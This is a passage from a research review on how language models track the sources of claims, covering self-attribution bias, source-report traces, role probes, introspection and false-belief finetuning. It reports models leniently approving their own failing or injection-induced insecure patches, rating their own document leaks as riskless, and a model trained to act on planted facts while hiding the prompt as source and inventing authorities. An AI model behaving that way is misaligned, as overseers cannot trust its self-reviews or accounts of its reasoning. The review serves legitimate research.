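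### Rating one's own work

A model's own words may influence it even when it cannot reliably identify them. Coding agents often review code they have just written, so leniency towards their own work could let errors through. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having ten models rate the same work presented in different places. In the baseline, the work appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other versions, it appeared in the model's previous turn, or the model produced and rated it in a single reply.

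One test used patches, which are small changes to a program meant to fix a problem. The researchers ran each patch to see whether it worked and compared the results with the model's ratings. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a user's message, a working patch almost always got a higher rating than a failing one (AUROC 0.99). The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in GPT-5's previous turn and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so the bias was greatest for the patches a reviewer most needs to catch.

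In another test, instructions hidden in the code had led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own work. In a simulation of office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length did not consistently reduce the bias.

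GPT-5 judged its own patches well when they appeared in a user's message, so the bias can't be explained simply by a model failing to detect the errors it is prone to make. The assistant tag alone doesn't explain it either, because Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when they appeared in Claude's own turn. In the coding tests, the bias mostly required both that the model had written the work and that the work appeared in its own turn. In the simulations of computer use, however, ratings also shifted for actions that the model had not generated.

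Stating who wrote a patch had little effect on the model's ratings. When the patch was in the user's message, average ratings stayed within about half a point on the ten-point scale whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. A test that uses other people's work, or only states who wrote it, could therefore miss most of the bias. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple exchanges and did not test whether the bias persists after compaction.

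### Holding to a first answer

Models also tend to stick with an answer when they can see that they gave it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second message gave advice from another model with a stated accuracy, such as 70%, and allowed the first model to change its choice. The other model was fictitious, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They either left the first model's answer visible in its previous turn or replaced it with "xx".

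The main results come from Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 conditions.

| Condition | Changed its answer when the first answer was hidden | Changed its answer when the first answer was visible |
|---|---|---|
| All types of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Opposing advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| All types, first answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

The model never changed its answer when it received no advice and could see its first answer. Seeing that answer also raised its confidence by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer gave it no new information. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when they could see them.

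The last row of the table suggests that the model was not just following whatever answer was in its context. Kumaran and colleagues also replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one in a very easy task, and the model changed it 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying. The bias remained when the prompt contained all the facts needed to answer, which counts against the idea that the visible answer had outweighed what the model recalled from its weights.

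Telling the model that another model had given the answer removed this bias, whereas Khullar and colleagues found that stating authorship barely changed ratings. The two results may be compatible, because Kumaran and colleagues attributed an answer in the model's own turn to another model, while Khullar and colleagues changed the stated author of work in a user's message. A statement about authorship might cancel the effect of text appearing in the assistant's turn but not create that effect for text elsewhere. Researchers could test this by telling a model that another model wrote the patch in its previous turn.

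Gemma and GPT-4o also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses a. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in b should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence on average 2.6 times as much as this rule requires, while supporting advice changed it only 1.1 times as much. Showing Gemma its first answer more than offset this overreaction and left it slightly overconfident. The overreaction may help explain why the models in Li and colleagues' study so readily gave up correct answers when a user or document disagreed, since their own answers were not in the prompt.

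Models also assign more confidence to an answer in their own turn than to the same answer from a user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports differences of up to 26% across six open models, for both correct and incorrect answers. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the confidence a model states in words mainly reflects its readiness to commit to an answer, whereas the probabilities it assigns to possible answers track correctness. But the boost from seeing a first answer appeared in those probabilities too, so it doesn't come only from how models describe their confidence.

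One remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This reduced overconfidence without retraining, but it works by misinforming the model about where the answer came from. In the launch example, the harness could present Riverside Hall as the user's idea to get a more critical assessment of the venue. If that message stayed in the conversation, the model could later report that the user had chosen the hall. The harness could avoid this by running the assessment in a separate conversation and returning only the verdict.

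## What measurements inside the network show

When a model's output attributes a passage to itself or a fact to a document, that output alone doesn't show how the model arrived at the answer. Researchers with access to the model's activations can investigate this by changing part of its internal state, keeping the visible text the same, and asking again where the passage or fact came from.

### The trace behind a source report

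Afendulev and colleagues designed their experiment with France and Tokyo to allow this kind of edit. They began with 155 facts, such as the capital of France, and wrote seven one-sentence documents for each. One stated the fact, two stated something false, two gave a similar fact about something else ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa"), and two were on unrelated topics ("Snow melted slowly on the hills"). The researchers instructed the models to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted what the models knew, and otherwise to answer from their own knowledge. They then asked for the source of the answer, which a model had to give as "context" or "knowledge". The models answered "Paris" after both the true document and the sentence about snow, but reported "context" after the first and "knowledge" after the second.

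The researchers considered three ways a model might produce this report. It might reread the document to check for the answer. It might compare the answer with its own knowledge and report "knowledge" if the two agree. Or it might use a trace that the earlier computation left in the key-value cache.

For each token and layer, the cache holds two vectors, a key and a value. A token's key affects how strongly later tokens attend to it, and its value is the information they receive from it. The seven documents for a fact all had the same number of tokens, so the question and answer occupied the same positions in every run. This let the researchers copy cache entries between runs.

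As described earlier, deleting or replacing the false document after the answer never changed the report, which counts against the idea that models reread the document to decide what to report. In the reverse test, a model answered "Paris" from its own knowledge, and the researchers then replaced the irrelevant document with one that stated the answer. The model still reported "knowledge". The models could quote the replacement document in every case, so they had access to the new evidence but didn't base their reports on it.

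Copying the cache for the question and answer from another run changed the model's report in every eligible case. Both runs contained the same question and answer, so comparing the answer with stored knowledge cannot explain the change. The copying itself was not the cause either, since no report changed when the researchers copied from a run with the same kind of document.

In three of the four models, most of the trace was in the question's part of the cache. Copying only that part changed between 75% and 100% of reports, while copying only the answer's part changed at most 3%. In the fourth model, OLMo 3.1 32B, changing the report sometimes required copying both. The other three therefore compute much of the trace before writing any of the answer. However, the question's part includes the formatting tokens just before the reply, where the model works out its first word, so the trace could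 still reflect a choice between sources.

### Steering the report

The researchers next looked for a direction in the value vectors that distinguishes the two reports. They compared runs in which the document supported the answer with runs in which it was irrelevant:

d(ℓ, s) = mean over facts of [V̄(ℓ, s, supporting) − V̄(ℓ, s, irrelevant)]

V′(ℓ, t) = V(ℓ, t) ± α · d(ℓ, s)

Here ℓ is a layer, s is either the question or the answer, and V̄ is the average value vector over the tokens of s. The first line defines the direction d as the typical difference that a supporting document makes. The second line edits the value vector V of each token t in the question or answer. Adding d makes the cache look more as though the document had supported the answer, and subtracting it does the opposite. α sets the strength of the edit, which at α = 1 is as large as the average difference between the two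 kinds of run.

The researchers fitted the directions on some types of fact, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and tested them on others, such as authors and inventors. The table shows the share of reports that changed, first for OLMo 3 7B and then for Qwen3 8B.

| Document | Original report | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | Knowledge | 42.6% / 4.9% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
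| Neutral sentence | Knowledge | 12.8% / 0% | 88.5% / 2.4% | 100% / 100% |
| False statement | Context | 0% / 12.5% | 60.5% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| True statement | Context | 0% / 0% | 46.6% / 96.6% | 98.9% / 100% |

Random directions of the same size changed at most 1.1% of reports at these strengths.

Reversing nearly every report took edits up to three times as large as the natural difference, so steering alone doesn't show that models rely on this direction in normal use. A test without amplification gives stronger evidence. The researchers copied only the components of the keys and values along the fitted directions from one run into another, and this changed 97.9% of reports in OLMo and 100% in Qwen. They then copied the whole cache for the question and answer but restored the original components along those directions, and almost no reports changed (1.1% and 0%). Restoring other components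 that accounted for a similar amount of the difference between runs had little effect. The fitted directions therefore carry almost all the information that lets the copied cache change reports.

It is less clear what that information means. The researchers kept only runs with the expected answer and report, but this excluded few runs in most conditions. The larger problem is that they defined the expected report by the type of document. If a model answers "Paris" after reading that the capital is Paris, the expected report is "context", but it might have recalled the answer anyway. The trace could therefore record that a supporting document was available, that the model used it, or both.

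The researchers tried to separate these possibilities by giving the model the same false document in two runs and changing the instructions, so that it followed the document in one run and its own knowledge in the other. Directions fitted to the difference between the runs also changed many reports. But the model's answers differed between the runs too, so the directions may partly reflect the answers themselves.

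All the dialogues were shorter than 300 tokens. The transplants worked almost as well when the researchers replaced the one-sentence documents with paragraphs from Wikipedia, where 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the copied cache. They did not test steering on these paragraphs or test long conversations, where several documents and many turns may have contributed to an answer. Compaction would remove the trace, because the model computes a new cache from the summary.

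### Which speaker the model perceives

The cached trace concerns the model's own answer, while Ye and colleagues measured which role a model's activations assign to the text it is reading.

In normal conversations, text inside user tags usually reads like a request, and text inside reasoning tags usually reads like someone working through a problem. A probe trained on such conversations might learn to recognise the style instead of the tag. To prevent this, the researchers took 1,250 passages of ordinary web text and made five versions of each, wrapped in system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool tags. The words were identical in all five versions, so the probe could only learn the effect of the tag. For each token, the probe gives a probability for each role, and the researchers call the probability of the user role "userness".

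They first tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's replies. The average for the reasoning was still 83% after the researchers removed all the tags. It was 85% when they put the entire conversation inside user tags, and the probe gave that same reasoning only a 2% probability of being user text. Although the probe was trained only to detect tags, it was responding almost entirely to style.

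The researchers repeated the test on four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, using 200 real conversations. When they moved user-written text into tool tags, its userness remained between 76% and 88%, though it should have fallen to about zero. The probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. The pattern began in the early layers and did not reverse in later ones.

The probe was also less likely to classify a token as system text the further the token was from the start of the input. Inserting more system tags didn't help.

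Ye and colleagues conclude that models represent a tag and the matching style as the same signal. The evidence is strong but incomplete. The probe learned from web text that did not resemble any of the five roles, so its training did not teach it to ignore a misleading style. The activations may also contain a separate signal for the tag that this probe missed. Researchers could look for one by training a probe on text whose style and tag often don't match.

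The signal the probe found seems to affect behaviour, even if another such signal exists. The probe's readings predicted how models would respond to mislabelled text, and models can give undue authority to text they attribute to a more trusted speaker.

### From the prompt or from the weights

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) shows that a probe can also predict whether a name in a model's answer came from the prompt or from the model's weights.

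The researchers built their training data, AttriWiki, from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. They chose names from each passage, such as a person or a town, and tested whether the model could supply each name without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed every mention of the name, so the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in and removed a different name, so the model had to find the answer in the passage. Each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with the name. This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, without manual labeling.

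The researchers scored the probes with macro-F1, which averages performance on the two classes and is 1 for a perfect classifier. A linear probe that combined several layers scored 0.91 to 0.92 on activations at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. A small neural network did slightly better. Classifiers given only the wording of the passage scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording was somewhat predictive but could not account for the probes' scores.

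Without further training, the linear probe was also 94% to 99.9% accurate on two other sets of questions. In SQuAD, the model had to find each answer in a passage, and in WebQuestions it had no passage and had to rely on its weights. A probe could have got these scores just by detecting whether the prompt contained a passage, so the researchers added irrelevant passages to questions that the model could answer unaided. The probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from the weights.

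In AttriWiki, the answer appears in the prompt whenever the correct label is "prompt" and never when it is "weights", so a probe could learn to detect just that the model is repeating a word. The researchers tested this by giving the model questions it could answer unaided, along with unrelated passages that happened to contain the answer. The linear probe's score fell to 0.724, and the neural network's to 0.541, close to chance. Some of these apparent errors may be correct, though, since seeing the word could have helped the model produce it.

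When the model knew the answer and also had a relevant passage, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the prompt. This figure can't be checked, because there is no independent record of which source the model used. As with the cached trace, the probe may be detecting that the passage contained the answer, whether or not the model relied on it.

The probe could still be useful as a warning of errors. When a model should have recalled an answer but the probe indicated it had relied on an irrelevant passage, errors were up to 70% more common. When it should have used the passage but relied on its weights, they were about 30% more common. Many answers were wrong even when the model had used the right source.

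A signal that a probe can read may not be available to the model when it answers questions about itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment that seemed to show that models do have access to such signals. In the experiment, models saw claims that contradicted their knowledge, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They then had to learn from examples to predict how strongly their own activations favoured the stored fact and how strongly they favoured the claim.

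Llama 3 70B was right about the stored fact 46% of the time and about the claim 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the input vectors for the two names, "France" and "Rome", and it scored 50% and 55%. The model could therefore have made its predictions from the names, perhaps from how common they are, without any access to its activations. This objection doesn't apply to the transplants by Afendulev and colleagues, in which the report changed although all the text stayed the same.

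### Making an inserted word seem intended

The experiments so far concern answers that a model really gave. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether editing a model's activations could make it accept as its own a word that someone else had put in its turn.

He showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. The model usually called it an accident. He then repeated the conversation, but added a vector representing "bread" to the activations for the original sentence, before the prefilled reply. The model accepted the word as intentional more often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread.

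Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the vector for a different word did not have the same effect, so the model was not simply becoming more willing to accept any prefilled word. The right vector had to be added before the prefilled word, as if the model had been planning to say it. Adding it afterward, while the model was reading the question about the word, had no similar effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly among the Claude models he tested.

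His explanation is that the model compares the word in its turn with what it had been about to produce, which is still recorded in its earlier activations. This would explain much of the behaviour in the previous section, where models denied writing odd insertions and accepted good imitations as their own.

A simpler possibility is that the vector made the sentence itself seem to be about bread, so "bread" would be a sensible reply whether or not the model had planned it. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence word for word, but a model can copy a sentence correctly while misinterpreting it. He acknowledges that the model might draw on its reading of the text, a fully formed intention, or something in between. On either account, the model's judgement depends on activations from before the inserted word, and an experimenter can alter them to make the model falsely claim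 authorship.

### Noticing a planted concept without knowing its source

In another test, Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It never claimed to notice an injected thought when he had injected nothing.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of cases and Llama 3.1 405B in 4% to 32%, depending on which layer the researchers edited. Neither model reported one in any of the 80 control conversations. But the models named the right concept in at most 14% of cases, and their wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses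 were "apple".

In a further test, run only on Qwen, the researchers stopped the injection just before the model began its reply. Qwen reported an injection about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect something unusual without identifying it, and that correct guesses come mainly from the injection continuing to influence what the model writes.

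Even the detection partly reflects a bias towards saying yes. At many layers, injecting a concept made the models about as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had. At one of the layers where the two rates differed clearly, Qwen still claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald treated the gap between the two rates as evidence that models have direct access to their own states. They lost confidence in this after finding that a longer prompt reduced the models' claims about themselves by a similar amount.

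Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection from an unusual prompt. In some conversations they injected a concept into the model's activations, while in others they only told the model it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injection in both cases. When the researchers offered "manipulated through the prompt" as a separate answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. A model that can't tell whether an oddity came from its input or from a change to its activations fails at a form of source monitoring. Singh and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out self-monitoring, since a model might represent its own states without knowing what caused them.

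Evidence suggests that detection involves more than a tendency to say yes. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced detection through Gemma 3 27B and found features that respond to many kinds of injection and suppress other features that normally produce the answer "no". Naming the injected concept relied on largely separate processes in later layers. The base model, before post-training, claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. These findings fit the view that models detect anomalies in general, and suggest that post-training makes the detection selective.

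The prompt also affects whether a model uses such a signal. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a model's key-value cache and then asked the model about the injection. By default, the injection had almost no effect on the model's answers, but when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access earlier cached states, the model reported the injection in 39.9% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that its cache contains no trace of an injection.

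These criticisms mostly concern whether models notice an injection, and none of the critics repeated the test with the prefilled word. The effect in that test depended on whether the injected concept matched the word, so a general sense that something is unusual cannot explain it.

### A reliable trace and a mistaken speaker

Models keep a usable trace of how they produced an answer, but they misjudge who is speaking. These findings are compatible because they concern different distinctions. Afendulev and colleagues gave models a choice between "context" and "knowledge", so the models never had to say who had supplied the information in the context. Ye and colleagues measured how models represent the speaker of a text, but did not ask the models where an answer had come from. A model could correctly report that it found a fact in its context and still credit the wrong person.

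Suppose the event page in the launch example includes a visitor's comment: "I'd like two of the early tickets, since they're only $30." The model uses that price in a budget. If the user asks whether the model looked up the price or guessed, the trace may lead the model to answer correctly that the price was in its context. If the user then asks "Did I tell you that?", the model may wrongly say yes, because the comment sounds like something a user would write.

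The cached trace resembles the traces of mental effort that people use to recognise their own ideas. Misidentifying the speaker is more like confusing two people with similar voices.

No experiment has yet combined changes in writing style with cache copying. Researchers could put the same fact in a tool result in two runs, written like a user's message in one and like a web page in the other, and ask the model who supplied it. They could then copy the cache for the question and answer from one run to the other. If the model credited the user only when the text sounded like one, and copying the cache transferred that mistake, then the cache itself would encode the wrong speaker.

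## What training keeps of where a claim came from

Brink and colleagues trained a probe that could often detect when an answer came from the model's weights, but it couldn't identify the training document that supplied the answer. Models usually can't identify the document either.

### Why the source drops out

During pretraining, a model learns to predict each token of a document from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce the loss

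L(θ) = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where xₜ is the token at position t. The loss depends only on the text. If two websites publish the same paragraph, either copy would change the weights in the same way at a given point in training, and later documents would then change many of the same weights again. Suppose the event page in the launch example ends up in the training texts of a later model. That model may learn that tickets cost $40, but nothing in the loss requires it to learn that the price came from the event page.

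A model retains a claim's source more easily when the training texts mention it. For example, a model can answer that Darwin proposed natural selection because many documents credit him with it. The model learns the source like any other fact and can get it wrong in the same way. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) argue in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* that models give unreliable citations because standard pretraining neglects attribution.

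### Adding document labels

Khalifa and colleagues trained a model to predict a document's source as well as its text. They generated 100,000 short documents of facts about fictitious people and gave each one an identifier made from the surnames in the document, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They first trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on all the documents. They then used half of the documents to teach it to answer questions and cite identifiers, and tested it on the other half.

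The results depended on where the identifier appeared. At the start of a document, it helped the model predict the text, but citing requires predicting the identifier from the text. At the end, the model had to predict the identifier from the whole document, whereas a question supplies only one fact. Both versions cited poorly on the second half. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. When the model trained this way answered correctly, its first choice of document was right 47.3% of the time.

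Repeating the identifier made the training text about 80% longer and left the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A shorter version put the identifier only at the end, which taught the model to recite the rest of the document first and made each answer longer. The model also had to be trained on several copies of each document, with the sentences in different orders, before it could connect single facts to the identifier.

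Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, repeated the attempt with real documents and used titles as labels. They gave Qwen2.5 7B further pretraining on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and fictional documents that were new to the model. In one version, they appended the title to each passage. In another, called active indexing, they added synthetic questions and answers. Some of these named a document and asked about its contents, and others combined facts from several documents and cited the title for each. The table shows the percentage of the models' citations that were correct.

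| Training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | New fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further pretraining | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Titles appended | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Active indexing | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted to cite | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |

GPT-4.1 scored 93 out of 100 for the accuracy of its answers about the scientific papers, but none of its citations were correct. Comparing it with the Qwen models is a little unfair, because the software limited the Qwen models to a list of real titles. The Wikipedia scores are high even without further training, probably because models memorise many Wikipedia titles and because the title is often the name of the thing being asked about.

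Active indexing added 2.75 billion tokens to the original 390 million, about seven times as much text. The model could then cite sources without looking anything up, while a comparable retrieval system needed about 130 times as many input tokens for each question.

Huang and colleagues also showed that a model can memorise a label without being able to use it. In an experiment on the fictional documents alone, more passes over the text with appended titles raised the model's accuracy at naming a full document's title from 27.0% to 74.6%. But its accuracy at naming the title from only a question and its own answer fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. Active indexing scored 95.2% and 54.2% on these two tests. Guessing from the subject matter doesn't explain this success, since the model's citations were still right about 40% of the time when many other titles resembled the question more closely than the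 correct one.

This training teaches the model to associate a claim with a title, which is different from keeping a record that it learned the claim there. If the researchers had attached the wrong titles, the model would presumably have learned to cite those instead. The scoring of the Wikipedia and web answers also accepted any document that supported the claim, so it didn't test whether the model had learned the claim from that document.

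### Labels in front of the text

Other researchers have put labels in front of documents to make pretraining more efficient rather than to teach citation. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts each document's web address before its text, then omits the addresses in the last part of training so that the model also works without them. This made pretraining up to 33% faster with almost no extra computation. Adding a suitable address to a prompt could also improve the model's answers and reduce harmful ones.

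The label has to be detailed to help. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained with detailed labels needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion tokens without them, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference.

Putting an address at the start of a document trains the model to predict the text from the address. To name a source, the model has to predict the address from the text, which it doesn't automatically learn from the same training. Huang and colleagues note that such labels can steer a model's behaviour but don't teach it to cite.

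The labels can even make a model worse at working out what kind of text it is reading. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments on artificial languages, models trained with labels were less accurate at inferring hidden properties of the text from short prompts than models trained without them. With longer prompts, they did about as well at this and better on other tasks. A model that normally receives the label may get less practice at inferring these properties from a few words.

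### Learning more from reliable sources

A model might learn more from one source than from others even if it can't name that source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with invented names for famous people. A typical training text began with one of two random strings, which served as source tags, and stated that "xyz" meant Cleopatra. Other texts contained questions and answers about xyz. The answers always fitted the person in the definition when the definition had one tag, and never did when it had the other.

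In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions, each with one of the two tags, but without any questions. All of the new definitions were correct, yet the model later answered questions better about those with the reliable tag. The tags were meaningless strings, so the model must have learned the difference in the first stage. The effect was small, and it weakened when the tags predicted reliability less consistently. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters.

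One result doesn't fit the idea that the model had come to trust the reliable tag. When asked directly whom a name referred to, the model did better on definitions with a third tag that it had never seen, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why. They also did not ask the model which tag had come with a definition. The experiment therefore shows that a claim's source can affect how much a model learns from it, but not that the model can report the source.

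More natural signs of reliability seem to matter less. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on thousands of generated documents that present a false claim as true. They rewrote the documents to credit the claims to well-known experts and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. The credited source made no difference to how strongly the model adopted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the claims on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

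The two studies are compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first trained their model on texts in which the tag perfectly predicted the truth, whereas the experts' names did not predict the truth in this way for Slocum's model.

Whether a model repeats a claim may depend more on how much of the training text supports it than on who makes it. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) compared models' answers about disputed medical claims with the models' training documents. Models were more likely to repeat a claim when a larger share of the documents that mentioned it supported it, and this share predicted repetition better than the number of supporting documents did. The answers also depended on how the question was worded. Two of the models denied that there was evidence of microchips in vaccines, but gave technical-sounding explanations when asked *how* vaccines contain microchips.

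### Documents marked as false

A warning on a document seems a much clearer signal than an author's reputation. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents about false claims, some plausible and some absurd. At the top of each document, they added a disclaimer saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the disclaimer also identified the false parts.

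The disclaimers weakened the model's belief in absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on more plausible claims, such as those about a golfer's career or how Roman concrete repairs itself. Yet when the researchers showed the model one of these documents and asked whether it was trustworthy, it easily identified the document as false. The model could use the warning while reading, but the warning did not stop it from asserting the claim after training.

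In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) found the same failure in Qwen3 8B. One set of about 10,000 documents described the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another described a fictional dentist. Two other tests used short documents about invented novelists and a mixture of other invented subjects. Some models trained on the plain documents, and others trained on versions that began and ended with emphatic statements that the content was untrue. A third group trained on the plain documents through a module called Goggles, which changes how the model learns from them. The table shows how often the trained models treated the content as false.

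| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain documents | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents marked as false | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Plain documents with Goggles | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

Penman suggests that the warnings may fail because they are only a small part of the text the model learns to predict. Training on the rest of the document still rewards the model for predicting the false story in detail.

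Goggles is a module that edits gradients, the changes that training calculates for a model's weights. Penman first told a copy of the model that the documents were fictional and had it answer questions. He then trained the module to edit the gradients so that a model learning from the documents would give similar answers without being told. The module could then be applied to documents it had not been trained on. Training it took about 190 hours of processor time on high-end chips, and each new model or type of label requires a new module. It also stopped working when the model's learning rate was lower than the one the module had been trained for.

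A second version of the module taught the model a specific source for the documents, which was that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted them as a test. When these models rejected a claim about the dentist, they named this source 79% of the time. They did so 10% of the time for Sheeran, where fewer of the questions called for it, and never when answering unrelated questions. But Penman chose this source himself, and the Sheeran and dentist documents actually came from an earlier study. Training can thus give a model a source to report, but whether that source is accurate depends on the label its trainers chose.

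### Corrections, pretence and missing attributions

Changing the content of a document works better than adding a warning. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a Qwen3.5 model on Facebook posts saying that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the trained models asserted that there had been arson arrests. They did so in 3 of 36 answers after training on corrected versions of the same posts, and in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The samples are small, and results varied between training runs. After training on the false posts, the models made the claim in 2 to 8 of the 12 answers from each run.

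The models often retained the story of the arrests but not the number. Losing a distinctive figure like 183 makes it harder for a reader to trace the claim back to the posts.

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes that 5% to 10% of the finetuning text consist of false claims, each labeled as false and paired with a correction. The failure of plain disclaimers suggests that any benefit would have to come mostly from the corrections.

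Slocum and colleagues found one kind of framing that prevented the model from adopting false claims. They replaced the documents with conversations in which a system message stated that a set of claims was false and told the assistant to pretend they were true. After this training, the model didn't believe the claims when the message was absent. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role rather than what it normally asserts. The model may also have learned less because the system message already contained the story, which made the replies easy to predict. But putting a disclaimer that summarised the story at the top of each document didn't stop the model from adopting the claims, so predictability can't be the whole explanation.

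Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning a source that is still in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, wanted a model that would treat any statement inside a special tag in its prompt as established knowledge, which would be useful for safety tests. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about false facts, with a tag before each document containing its fact. They then put new facts in the tag. Before training, the model usually named the prompt as the source when it acted on such a fact. It acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt in only 9% of answers to simple questions. That rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

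The trained model sometimes invented supporting authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated. It still tended to name the prompt as its source for claims about events after its training data ended. In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model only if it used the fact without naming the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. This reduced such mentions further. They caution that the measurements are harder to trust after training that directly targets them, since a model may learn to hide a source it still recognises.

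Direct questions can also mislead about how a false claim affects a model. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, then used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cards. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of cases, but their yes-or-no answers led to the false card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Some models that still preferred the true capital when asked directly gave yes-or-no answers that led to the false card.

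### How far this resembles imagination inflation

People become slightly more confident that an event happened after imagining it, and models come to assert stories that their training texts explicitly marked as untrue. In both cases, imagining or reading a claim makes it more believable, even though nobody has vouched for it. Plausibility also seems to matter in both cases. Disclaimers helped models reject claims only when the claims were absurd, and people's confidence in imagined events rose less when they had to judge how plausible the events were.

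The differences are larger. Imagining an event rarely convinces people that it happened, but the models in Penman's experiments mostly presented the false claims as true. Those models had also trained on up to 10,000 documents, whereas participants in most studies imagined an event once or a few times. Slocum and colleagues found that models typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to adopt a claim.

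Slocum and colleagues' document training may be more like repeatedly hearing someone else's story than like imagining one, because other models wrote the documents. Their pretending experiment is closer to imagining, since it trained the model to reply as though the claim were true. In that experiment, the model did not adopt the claim.

Training on invented documents can also make a model worse at telling fact from fiction in general. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained Qwen3 14B on synthetic documents that described an AI system with unusual habits. They then measured how likely the model was to call various people and things "real" rather than "fictional". The probability rose from 1% to 55% for Harry Potter and from 3% to 53% for the Tyrell Corporation, a company from science fiction, though neither was related to the documents.

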